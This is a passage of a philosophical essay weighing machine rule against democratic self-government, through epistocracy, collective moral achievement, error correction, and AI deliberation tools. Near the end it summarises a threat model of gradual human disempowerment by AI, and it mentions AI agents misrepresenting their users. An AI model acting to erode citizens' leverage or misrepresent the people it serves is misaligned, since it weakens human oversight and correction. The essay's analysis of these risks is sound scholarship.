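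Part of her case depends on the limits of present systems, which she objects judge people by statistics about others, such as those who share a postcode. This is a good objection to crude risk scores, but experienced doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients, and the ideal machine would take into account everything relevant about the individual. Her main argument is about who decides, not how accurately, so it doesn't depend on this objection.

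Such a right can harm the people it is meant to respect. If software wrongly refuses fewer disability claims than human assessors do, keeping the assessors means more people lose money they need. Many of them would surely prefer a correct decision to a caring assessor. People also often give cases less attention than Susienka describes. A magistrate with forty cases to hear before lunch may bear very little of the weight of deciding any of them.

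These problems suggest letting the person affected choose. A defendant could insist on a human judge, and a claimant who only wants the sum to be right could accept the machine. The right to a human decision would then hold even in the hard case, because it belongs to people who may value being heard by someone who understands what they stand to lose. It is a weaker objection to a machine setting interest rates or speed limits, where no official faces a particular person. Only Susienka's point about citizens losing their sense of responsibility applies there.

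### Whether there is a correct answer to know

All these objections are made on the assumption that the machine decides better. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity doubts that this assumption makes sense for politics as a whole. He has argued that machines cannot, even in principle, do the properly political part of government, so more data and computing power wouldn't help.

Some of his reasons are weak. In the UOC interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he says that machines lack common sense and need everything spelled out, which describes older programs better than current language models. He also says that a person would have understood at once that some migrants in the Dutch affair had made language mistakes and had not committed fraud, but many of the officials who handled the flagged files did not understand this.

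Innerarity is more persuasive when he criticises what he calls a "democracy of recommendations", which would infer people's wishes from their digital traces, much as Amazon suggests products. He argues that what people want politically depends on what they say they want. A woman's purchases may show that she drives everywhere, but she may still vote for a petrol tax because she thinks she ought to drive less. Her vote expresses that judgement, so it isn't just a less accurate measure of the preference her purchases reveal.

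Some political questions have correct answers. Robodebt, for example, would still have been wrong if a majority had liked it. Innerarity himself says that the world's problems are largely problems of ignorance, and he values democracy partly because it makes people less likely to keep repeating the same mistakes. A machine could correctly identify a policy as illegal, cruel or certain to fail.

Other questions have several acceptable answers. A town with money for either a library or a swimming pool may have good reasons for both but no decisive reason for either. Neither answer is correct until the residents choose, so the machine can't be better than they are at finding the correct one, even if it correctly predicts that most of them will choose the pool. It could still rule out a third plan that would bankrupt the town.

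## The argument from collective moral achievement

When a town chooses between a library and a swimming pool, there may be no wrong answer. But suppose the town had barred Black residents from its old pool, and the townspeople, after years of argument, voted to let everyone in. The question of whether to admit Black residents had a correct answer all along, and an accurate enough machine could have given it at once. Sean Donahue's argument implies that a people who left such questions to a machine would lose something even if the machine never made a mistake.

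It would lose the chance of collective moral achievement, which is a moral good that a people brings about by its own judgment and effort. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, adequate opportunity to develop "a record of meaningful moral achievement". The premises below are a reconstruction, not his own wording:

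1. It is valuable for a people to have an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. A people achieves a moral good only if it brings that good about largely through its own judgment and effort.
3. Under epistocracy, whoever is most likely to be correct makes the important moral decisions in politics, and the people as a whole does not.
4. So epistocracy denies a people an adequate opportunity to build such a record.
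5. A form of government that denies a people something this valuable is fundamentally flawed, even if its decisions are always correct.
6. So epistocracy is fundamentally flawed.

The argument applies to human experts as well as machines. If only a tenth of citizens passed Brennan's voting exam and that tenth ended an injustice, the achievement would belong to them, not to the people as a whole. But if nearly everyone passed, it is hard to see what the people would have lost, so the argument is weaker against mild forms of epistocracy.

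*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides objections to epistocracy into instrumental ones (that it has worse consequences) and non-instrumental ones (that it is wrong in itself, for example because it is a form of domination). Donahue's objection doesn't fit neatly into either group. The missing achievements would be a consequence of the machine's rule, but he doesn't claim that the machine would decide badly. This limits what the argument can prove, because giving up one good for a greater one is easier to justify than dominating people.

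### What makes something an achievement

Philosophers wrote little about achievement before Gwen Bradford's book on the subject appeared in 2015. In a summary of her view for *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product, such as being on top of Everest, may be worthless in itself. Climbing there is an achievement, but arriving by helicopter isn't. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

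A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that competence means roughly that the agent knows what she is doing. Someone who struggles towards a goal with a completely confused idea of how to reach it, and gets there by accident, has achieved nothing. But competence leaves room for some luck. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement even though luck played a part.

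Difficulty is usually something to avoid, so Bradford has to explain why a difficult process should be valuable. She relies on perfectionism, the theory that people flourish by exercising characteristically human capacities well. Achievement exercises reason, because it requires competence, and the will, because it requires effort. According to the review, however, a gifted poet may write superb poems without effort. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) also argues that Bradford relies too heavily on the will, and proposes that an achievement fully exercises any of a range of human capacities.

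The broader account suits Donahue better, because it is unclear whether a people has a will. A long public debate can exercise reasoning, sympathy and self-criticism even without a collective will. But these are capacities of individuals, so the value of a collective achievement may lie in what many people do together rather than in the flourishing of a separate being called "the people". Donahue could accept this, since no individual can reform a country's law alone.

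### How machines take achievements away

In 2019 the Go champion Lee Sedol retired, three years after losing 4–1 to the program AlphaGo. He saw no point in becoming the best human player if a machine would still be better. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use his case to introduce what they call achievement gaps in the workplace. These gaps, the reverse of responsibility gaps, occur when there is a good result but no worker deserves much credit for it.

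Danaher and Nyholm judge a worker's achievement by how valuable the result is, how far her actions rather than luck produced it, how much commitment it required, and how voluntarily she acted. Automation can reduce all of these except perhaps the last. An Amazon warehouse worker whose route comes from an algorithm may walk as far as before, but she no longer plans anything. Workers who supervise machines keep more of the credit, provided they understand and direct what the machines do.

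*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* replies that the worry rests on several conceptual ambiguities. A machine can end one kind of achievement but make room for a better one. Bradford similarly argues that washing clothes by hand is difficult enough to count as an achievement, but most of us use a washing machine because we have better things to achieve.

A people might treat government as a chore and look for achievements elsewhere. This is harder for a people than for a worker. A worker who loses an interesting job can still raise a family or learn the violin, but a people mostly acts through politics. If a machine makes peace with the neighbouring country, ends discrimination and decides how to treat refugees, individuals can still be kind to one another, but there is little left for them to do as a people. In this respect, Donahue's argument is stronger than the argument about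 work.

### Why a people's record should matter

Someone could accept all this and still ask why a people's achievements matter, as long as its members lead good lives. In *National Self-Determination*, a well-known defence of self-government that Donahue cites, Margalit and Raz (1990) derive the right to self-determination from the value of belonging to an "encompassing group". Members of such a group, which could be a nation, identify with it, and its culture shapes many parts of their lives. If outsiders despise the group or its culture decays, its members' self-respect and opportunities suffer.

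This explains why peoples matter, but it isn't enough for Donahue's argument. Margalit and Raz justify self-government instrumentally, on the grounds that a group's members are usually the best judges of what the group needs. A machine that understood Ireland's needs better than the Irish do would undermine that justification. Donahue therefore also needs the claim that part of the value of belonging to a people comes from what the people has done for itself.

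The way people talk about their countries gives this claim some support. They take pride in reforms that passed before they were born and feel shame about old massacres. If a citizen has to help pay for her state's wrongs because she belongs to it, it seems fair that she can also share in what it did well. But the comparison is imperfect, because she can owe money for a wrong without sharing the guilt, while someone who takes pride in a reform seems to be claiming some of the credit.

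Colonial rule looks like a test case for Donahue's argument. Most people think a colony had a complaint against its rulers even if they governed well, and Donahue could say the rulers denied the colony a moral record of its own. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* instead explains the complaint by the interest that persistently alienated groups have in redrawing political boundaries. On that account, nobody would have the same complaint against a machine whose rule the whole population welcomed. The colonial case therefore gives clearer support to self-government for people who want it than to Donahue's argument.

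### Ireland's marriage vote, with and without the voters

On 22 May 2015 Irish voters changed their constitution to allow two people to marry whatever their sex. About 1.2 million voted yes and 734,000 voted no, making Ireland the first country to introduce same-sex marriage by a national popular vote. Ireland had decriminalised sex between men only in 1993, and the referendum followed years of campaigning. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, had recommended the change. Before the vote, gay men and women went door to door telling strangers about their lives, and thousands of emigrants travelled home to take part.

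The vote meets Bradford's conditions fairly well. Persuading a largely Catholic country was difficult. The question was simple and the public had discussed it for a long time, so most voters knew what they were doing. The result was also good in itself, which Bradford doesn't require but a moral achievement presumably does.

Now suppose that a machine governs Ireland and is more accurate about justice than Irish voters are. On the same day, it issues the same amendment, word for word, giving couples the same right to marry. Suppose also that the machine has correctly worked out that most citizens would approve.

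Some of what is missing concerns the couples. In the first version, a woman can walk through her village knowing that most of her neighbours probably voted to let her marry. She couldn't learn that from the machine's amendment, although she might from a reliable opinion poll. Engelsberg Ideas points out a further difference: even if an AI system identified citizens' judgments, nothing would ensure that they had formed those judgments through informed debate with one another as equals. For example, a man who might have changed his mind after an awkward conversation with his nephew may never have had that conversation.

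Better polling and more conversation could make up for these losses, so Donahue needs a different one. The Irish people ended the exclusion in the first version but not in the second, even if everyone is equally happy with the law. This difference seems to matter by itself. If the machine had thrown away the 2015 ballots unread and announced a yes, the Irish would feel just as proud as they do now, but their pride would be mistaken, and most of them would be dismayed to find out. They seem to care about having made the change, not only about feeling that they made it.

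If the machine instead counted the votes accurately but would have overruled a vote against justice, a people that voted for justice would still seem to have achieved it themselves. Similarly, Frankfurt's Jones seems responsible for what he does on his own, even though Black would have stepped in if Jones had chosen otherwise.

If difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable, a country that had never excluded gay couples would have achieved less than Ireland, because it would have had no prejudice to overcome. Yet it would have treated its citizens better. A people shouldn't regret having had no injustice to end, which suggests that achievement can't be the most important thing about how a people is governed.

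### Who pays for the chance to improve

Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015. Suppose a machine with more accurate moral judgment would have introduced it in 1993. If a man's partner of twenty years died in 2005, Irish law taxed his inheritance as though the two had been strangers. He can fairly ask why he should have paid that tax so that other people could have the satisfaction of improving morally. It seems even worse for the majority to take credit for ending a wrong it had been committing.

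One reply is that the man belongs to the people too, and that the achievement is largely his if he campaigned for it. This is true of many gay men and women in Ireland, who did much of the persuading. But it doesn't help someone who died before the vote, and those who campaigned had to ask strangers for a right those strangers already had. Many of them might have preferred to have had the right in 1993 and to achieve something else.

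Donahue has a better reply in Ireland's own history. The 1993 reform followed a 1988 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in a case brought by the campaigner David Norris that Ireland's law against sex between men violated his rights. Foreign judges pushed the state to remove the threat of prison, and the Irish people still had a great deal left to achieve. A people can therefore have an adequate opportunity for achievement even if outsiders help to end some wrongs.

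The objection shows that the argument cannot justify delaying the end of a grave injustice. It would be wrong to keep people enslaved for another year so that the country that enslaved them could free them by its own effort. If the only options were a machine that would free them now and a parliament that might do so eventually, the machine should decide. The argument is stronger where the wrong is less serious or where the people would probably act almost as soon as the machine.

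### Building and obeying the machine

The builders of a perfectly just ruling machine would deserve credit for the difficult work of designing it more than for each good law it later made. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did remarkable work but did not work out the moves that beat Lee Sedol. This weakens the claim that a people who built and obeyed such a ruler would have achieved more than any referendum could. Most of the builders would also be engineers, perhaps at a foreign company. Even if the whole people took part, their great-grandchildren would inherit the machine and have no such achievement left to make.

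Obeying the machine could be a different kind of achievement. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Depending on a map app seems reasonable, but something seems wrong with depending on the moral one. Part of the problem is that someone who helps a neighbour only on the app's advice may not understand why her neighbour needs help, or care.

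On the other hand, refusing reliable moral advice can be reckless. The philosopher David Enoch argues that if you have good reason to think someone else is more likely to judge correctly, ignoring her exposes other people to the risk of your mistakes. Someone who overcomes their pride and listens may deserve praise.

The same is true of a people. Suppose the machine orders Ireland to take in 50,000 people whose homes have flooded, and the Irish would rather not. They pay higher taxes, open their schools and treat the newcomers decently. This takes effort, and it seems wrong to give them no credit. But they had no part in judging that the newcomers should come, so they are closer to the warehouse worker than to the climber. If the machine explained its reasons and persuaded them, they would regain some part in that judgment. But the more the outcome depends on whether they are persuaded, the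 less the machine is ruling them.

### Voters who change nothing and parliaments that decide

The yes side in Ireland won by about 467,000 votes, so no single vote changed the result. About two in five eligible voters did not vote. If an achievement requires a significant contribution, almost nobody in Ireland can count the result as their achievement.

Donahue distinguishes between a people and individuals to address this situation. The smallpox campaign could deserve credit that no single vaccinator had earned. But the campaign had managers and plans, whereas an electorate is poorly organised and usually fails Pettit's test. Ireland's vote is a better case than most, because the public argued about one question for a long time and then answered it directly. That resembles the kind of voting that Collins and Lawford-Smith think most clearly makes citizens part of the state.

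It remains awkward to say that "the Irish people" achieved something that more than 700,000 of them tried to prevent. A football team can win even if one of its players has a bad game, but we would hesitate to count a player who was trying to score for the other side among the winners. The best answer is probably that opponents helped make the decision a considered one by arguing their case and accepting the result. They can take credit for that, but not personal credit for the reform.

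A related objection is that citizens of a democracy already leave most decisions to others. In 2001, the Netherlands became the first country to allow same-sex couples to marry, through an ordinary act of parliament. If a people can't achieve anything through a decision they delegate, the Dutch people achieved nothing by this law, and they would lose little if a machine replaced their parliament.

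That seems too harsh on the Dutch. Campaigners spent years changing people's minds, voters chose the parties that took up the cause, and the members of parliament who passed the law were Dutch citizens whom other citizens could persuade or remove. The law passed because public opinion had changed. An accurate machine would have reached the same conclusion even if it had not, since the machine would have been following justice rather than Dutch opinion. But this reply works only where the public pays attention. Most technical regulations pass without any public judgment, so a people loses almost no moral achievement if a machine writes them.

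### How much the value weighs

Bradford accepts that achievement is often less important than our obligations to other people. A doctor shouldn't choose a harder operation just to do something impressive. Governments have strong obligations not to harm people, so a defender of machine rule can grant that collective moral achievement is valuable but insist that justice comes first.

Donahue intends his conclusion to hold however good machines become at finding correct decisions. In one sense it does, because greater accuracy can't turn the machine's decision into the people's achievement. But this built-in flaw of epistocracy may still be worth accepting. If the machine would prevent thousands of avoidable deaths a year, a people that refused it to keep its moral record free of outside help would make that record worse.

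The value of collective moral achievement counts for more when the machine's advantage is small, or when people could get most of that advantage by taking the machine's advice. The second case is more important in practice, because people rarely have to choose between being ruled by a machine and having no machine at all.

### Advisory, partial and revocable uses

An advisory machine can leave a people's achievement intact if it helps them make their own judgment. During the Irish campaign, opponents of the amendment warned about surrogacy, and the judge who chaired the independent Referendum Commission had to explain that the vote would not change surrogacy law. A machine could provide that kind of clarification faster. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* similarly approves of using AI to show a public what its members jointly think, as long as the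 public treats the result as a tool for understanding itself. It calls binding use of such results "profoundly disempowering".

A machine that only advises voters can end up ruling them without any change in the law. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that an opaque system with an excellent record may come to look infallible even when it has missed relevant considerations. If every recent referendum had matched the machine's recommendation, and newspapers treated any disagreement with it as ignorance, voters would be doing little more than approving its decisions. As a precaution, suggested by Howell's app, the machine could set out the evidence and the best arguments on each side and leave the moral judgment to citizens. Beginning with "vote yes" would invite them to skip that judgment. The machine could withhold its verdict until after the vote, though that would be irresponsible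 if it predicted a catastrophe.

Partial use means giving the machine only some decisions. Donahue's argument gives people a reason to keep deciding whom the law protects, whom the state punishes and what the country owes to outsiders, but not to keep doing routine work such as calculating pensions or scheduling trains. Sorting the two kinds of decision is itself a moral task, because a moral choice can look technical, as Robodebt's income averaging did.

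The argument is also compatible with a machine that can only block serious injustices, as a constitutional court does. Someone like the man who lost his partner would not have to wait for everyone else to improve before being protected, and when the people chose well by themselves, the achievement would still be theirs. This works only if the machine rarely steps in. If it struck down half of what parliament passed, legislators might stop asking whether a bill was just and wait to see whether the machine blocked it.

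A people might instead let the machine rule but keep the power to dismiss it. This is safer than handing over power permanently, but it preserves less of the people's moral achievement than it seems to. A passenger who takes a helicopter up a mountain hasn't climbed it, even if she could have got out and started climbing at any time. Voters who renewed the machine's mandate every five years would make only one moral decision each time, and they might make it badly if they had lost the habit of thinking about the decisions they had left to the machine. A better arrangement would limit each mandate to one subject, such as housing, and let it expire unless voters renewed it after debating the main moral choices the machine had made.

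## How self-governing bodies find and correct their errors

A mandate that expires lets voters take power back from a machine, but they have a reason to do so only if they find out that something has gone wrong. Even a machine that decides better than people will make some mistakes, so how good a government it is depends partly on how quickly anyone can find and undo them.

Karl Popper thought the main question about any government was how it finds and corrects its errors. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he complained that Plato had made "Who should rule?" the central question of political philosophy. That question invites answers such as "the wisest", and epistocracy, with or without a machine, is one of them. Popper expected even well-chosen rulers to be incompetent some of the time, so he asked instead how institutions could stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. He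 valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed.

John Dewey was interested in where knowledge of mistakes comes from. He wrote in 1927 that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Elizabeth Anderson develops this idea in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She prefers Dewey's account of democracy to two mathematical ones because it accounts for the diversity of participants, discussion as well as voting, and feedback such as elections and protests. One of her examples is village forestry groups in India and Nepal that left women out of decisions, although women gathered the firewood and knew much about the state of the forest.

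### From a wrong to a remedy

Suppose again that benefits software counts one-off back payments as regular income. Before the state can correct this, someone has to notice the error, report it and be believed. Someone then has to trace the decision to the people who made it, get it reversed and compensate those who lost money.

A claimant whose payment stops may assume that the agency has a good reason. If human caseworkers make these decisions, a neighbour with the same income might keep his benefit, and the two could compare letters. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, suggests that AI could reduce such inconsistency among low-level officials. That would be an improvement, but inconsistency is also a clue that somebody has made a mistake, and people lose that clue when software makes the same mistake about everyone.

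A claimant can report an error by appealing, writing to her member of parliament or talking to a journalist. A caseworker who has seen a hundred similar files can report it with much better evidence. If software handles the files by itself, there may be no such caseworker.

People with justified complaints may find it harder to be believed when the system is more accurate. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2 per cent wrong. If half of the 200 people affected complain, along with 5 per cent of the other 9,800, the agency receives 590 complaints, of which 100, or about one in six, are justified. If 5 per cent of decisions were wrong and people complained at the same rates, about one complaint in three would be justified. An official who dismisses every complaint is therefore right more often under the more accurate system. Protest helps because forty people outside the office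 with the same story about back payments are much harder to dismiss than one.

Tracing a decision is mainly the work of courts, parliamentary committees and reporters. Bell thinks AI's opacity and its reliance on unintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law. Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, adds that tools based on statistical regularities can obscure who is responsible and mishandle unusual cases. A claimant with an unusual case is also less likely to find others with the same complaint.

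The last two steps are often easier with software. If a court declares the rule on back payments unlawful, engineers can change it for every later claim within days, whereas retraining several hundred caseworkers takes months. If the agency has kept good records, it can also recalculate old claims and pay people who never complained. Elections matter most when a minister refuses to do any of this, though they are a poor way to correct a single error.

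Amartya Sen's work on famine gives some evidence of how much the early steps matter. Tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1958–61, while local officials reported inflated harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. India, with elections and a fairly free press, has had no famine on that scale since independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, and that the difference caused as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had. Newspapers and opposition parties are much better at exposing a sudden disaster than at keeping attention on a slow one.

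### Error rates and correction times

We can't tell much about how much harm a government does from its error rate unless we also know how long its errors last. The table compares four flaws in an office that makes 10,000 decisions a month. The last column assumes that everyone affected loses a monthly benefit from the start of the month in which the office decides their case until it fixes the flaw.

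| Share of decisions that are wrong | Months until the flaw is fixed | People harmed | Monthly payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 24 | 4,800 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 24 | 12,000 | 150,000 |
| 2% | 3 | 600 | 1,200 |

The arithmetic does not depend on whether the decision-maker is human. If the first row describes human officials and the second a machine, the officials do less harm even though they are wrong more often. The machine does far less harm if we swap their detection times, which puts the officials in the third row and the machine in the fourth.

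The more accurate system harms fewer people if it takes less than two and a half times as long to correct, or seven and a half months in this example. If missed payments matter more than the number of people harmed, the two systems break even at five months, because slow correction both adds victims and makes the earlier ones wait longer. A defender of machine rule therefore has to show both that the system has a low error rate and that people will keep looking for errors when it is nearly always right.

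### The mathematics of varied judgment

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a result that seems to favour large groups over single experts. Suppose three voters face a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

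If voters are worse than chance, the Condorcet jury theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each of 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. A shared prejudice can therefore make a large electorate almost certain to get an answer wrong.

The theorem also bears on the three-member benefits board that must decide whether a claimant received too much and knew it. Suppose each member is right about each condition 80 per cent of the time, again independently. If the claimant meets both conditions, voting on them separately leads to a penalty in 80 per cent of cases, and voting directly on the penalty in 70 per cent. If she received too much without knowing it, voting on the conditions wrongly penalises her in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for the direct vote. A board that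 cares most about avoiding wrongful penalties has some reason to vote on the penalty directly.

Most of the gain from adding voters depends on their being independent. If 101 voters are copies of one another, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, like a single voter. Real voters are somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose that the 101 voters repeat the view of one newspaper, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, on half of all questions and judge independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 79 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters cannot raise that above 80 per cent.

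Running one model a thousand times and taking a majority vote can remove random slips, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Using different models might work better if their mistakes differ. Some evidence on how alike their opinions are comes from a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) scored the opinions in each deliberation for similarity, on a scale where texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview with the user about the topic averaged 0.649. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably running on a wider range of models, were no more varied, at 0.747. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written alone began with the same phrase.

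The interview figure is based on only 33 opinions, and similar opinions may all be correct. But the results are a reason not to treat five models from five companies as five independent voters.

A less accurate judge can be more useful for catching errors than a copy of a good one. If a machine gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, a second copy that makes the same mistakes will catch none of them. An official who is right only 80 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, will catch about 160. She will also question 1,960 correct decisions, so someone has to recheck 2,120 files. That may be too many to do every month, but an agency could check a sample. The official also has to reach her own view before she sees the machine's answer, or her judgment will no longer be independent.

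### Officials who see different things

Officials differ in what they think matters as well as in how accurate they are. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka volunteered for eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States. On his first day, the office had stopped seeing people without appointments, and a man with two screaming children shouted at him. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) recalls feeling an urge to drop everything and help, then an urge to put the man in his place. Instead he stared blankly and said he was just doing his job.

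Zacka thinks that years of such pressure push officials towards one of three narrow outlooks. The caregiver concentrates on the client in front of her, the enforcer on people who may be cheating, and the indifferent official on getting through the files. The public expects the agency to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at once, and even an honest, competent and hard-working official with one of these outlooks can overlook some of what it owes them. Zacka therefore wants agencies to keep officials with different outlooks, who act as an "institutional irritant" to one another. If officials are ordered to cut off everyone who missed an interview, the enforcer may welcome the order, while the caregiver may know that half the letters went to old addresses.

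A review published by the LSE asks whether Zacka would have reached the same conclusions in a prison or an immigration agency. The doubt is reasonable because such places may attract people with similar outlooks or train them to think alike. A variety of outlooks also helps only if somebody listens, and the Dutch tax authority's managers did not listen when their own lawyer objected.

Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, applies Zacka's types to software. She argues that AI systems in public administration often act like indifferent bureaucrats, and that using them can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. An agency could respond by telling one model to think like a caregiver and another like an enforcer. This might help with foreseeable problems, but somebody has to choose the outlooks in advance, and the most useful objection to an order may come from an outlook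 that nobody thought to include.

Schmitz and Bryson worry more about how many people remain in an agency than about whether its machines are identical. Having many different officials lets some of them question instructions or blow the whistle. An agency that cuts its staff may have too few people to cope with a crisis or remember why it adopted a rule, and it may be less able to resist an extreme but legal policy. Such resistance can also block a good reform that voters have chosen, so an agency needs officials who can object openly and be openly overruled, but who can't quietly block policies they dislike.

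### Mistakes about aims

Some errors are about means. If a government cuts benefits to save money, but its emergency housing bill then rises by more than the cuts saved, it has failed by its own standard, and an accountant can show this without disputing the aim. Machines are well suited to finding such errors. Errors about ends are harder to find, because a policy can achieve its aim even when the aim is bad.

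From 1935 to 1975, Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people under laws partly intended to stop people officials considered unfit from having children. Many agreed only under pressure, and some had no real choice. Experts and parties across parliament supported the policy. A machine told to pursue that aim would have selected people more consistently, and an audit against the law's own targets would have found no problem.

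The people sterilized under Sweden's sterilization law knew from the beginning that they were being wronged, and some said so, but officials who had classed them as feeble-minded had little reason to listen. It took decades for enough other people to believe them. Sweden changed the law in 1976 but didn't compensate the victims until 1999, two years after newspaper articles by the journalist Maciej Zaremba set off a public scandal.

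This history also supports a serious objection to relying on democratic correction. A majority can be very slow to correct a wrong that it doesn't suffer, especially if those who suffer it can't vote. Sweden was a democracy throughout. In Switzerland, male voters rejected women's right to vote in national elections by two to one in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, refused women the vote in cantonal affairs as late as April 1990, and the country's highest court overruled them that November. A machine that was right about justice would have ended both wrongs immediately.

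A machine could have helped Sweden correct its sterilisation policy only if people had recognised that the machine was right. In 1934 most Swedish politicians would probably have trusted a machine that recommended sterilisation and assumed that one that condemned it was faulty. Voters have the same blind spots, but an electorate has some chance of overcoming them because it changes as excluded groups win the vote, children grow up with different views and reporters dig up old files. A machine that kept the aims its first users had approved would lack these sources of change. To have them, it would need to learn from later critics and distinguish those who had noticed something new from those who were wrong.

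That distinction is hard to draw when everyone assumes the ruler is correct. Fabienne Peter argues in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* that theories which value democracy for reaching correct results tend to treat lasting dissent as error. But engaging with dissenters can bring out something that nobody yet understands well. Dewey would add that people discover what is worth aiming at partly by living with the results of their earlier choices. If so, the people affected by a policy supply evidence about its ends that no ruler, however intelligent, could have collected in advance.

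### Machines that help people correct themselves

AI can also help people find and correct errors. A program could review every refusal a benefits agency issued in the past year and report that claimants with back payments lost their benefits unusually often. The program should not be a copy of the software it checks, and it would be more useful if a court, an auditor or a claimants' group could run it without the agency's permission.

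Researchers have also tried to improve public deliberation. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts statements the group might agree on, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

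In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority, just over 56 per cent, preferred the machine's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards, but exchanging opinions alone did not reduce division.

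A group can agree and still be wrong, though. In Sweden in 1934, a good mediator might have drafted a popular statement in favour of sterilisation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that an AI mediator's first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions gave the minority extra weight. That is a flaw if the system is meant to represent a group's views proportionally, but it could help the group find its mistakes, since the people a policy hurts are often a minority.

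*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The respondents judged the idea without seeing an AI facilitator's work, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the discussion loses some of the people most likely to notice the AI's faults.

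*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) proposes that summaries of public opinion should work like a compass, which shows directions without prescribing a route. In a similar spirit, *Habermolt* lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has said. Every week the site also emails each user about the recent action by her agent that seems most likely to misrepresent her. But a language model chooses that action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's own record of her views, so it could miss misrepresentations that come from errors in the record.

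### Keeping the ability to reverse course

People who find an error may be unable to correct it if they have lost the skill to do the work themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. A few months after they started, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. This is not proof, because the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that skill can fade quickly.

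Suppose the benefits agency dismissed its assessors and needs 18 months to hire and train new ones. After three months, it discovers that 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and that the supplier can't repair the software. The errors will then last 21 months and harm 4,200 people, instead of the 600 harmed if the agency could stop using the software at once. The supplier might also go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a system on which a government depends can become a tool of blackmail.

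People can also lose the power to insist on a change. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any machine seizing control. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over more of this work, a government could safely ignore a strike and would no longer have to worry that its police might refuse an order. Citizens might still vote, but they would have less to bargain with if a government ignored the result. Economic and cultural changes could reinforce the trend, since money and influence would also depend less on people.

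This is a forecast, and the closest precedents are mixed. Governments that rely on oil revenue need little from their taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic. Norway, however, was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens if they are in place first, but Norway still needs its citizens to staff its offices and its army.

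Popper advised making reforms small enough to undo. An agency that followed his advice could introduce the software in one region and keep human assessors in another. Any difference in refusal rates would then need explaining. Even after a national launch, the agency could give 500 of each month's 10,000 claims to assessors who decide them without seeing the machine's answer. At half an hour per claim, this would take about two full-time assessors. If 2 per cent of the machine's decisions were wrong, the sample would include about ten of its errors each month. The whole caseload would need more than thirty assessors, but these two would still know how to do the work and could teach others.
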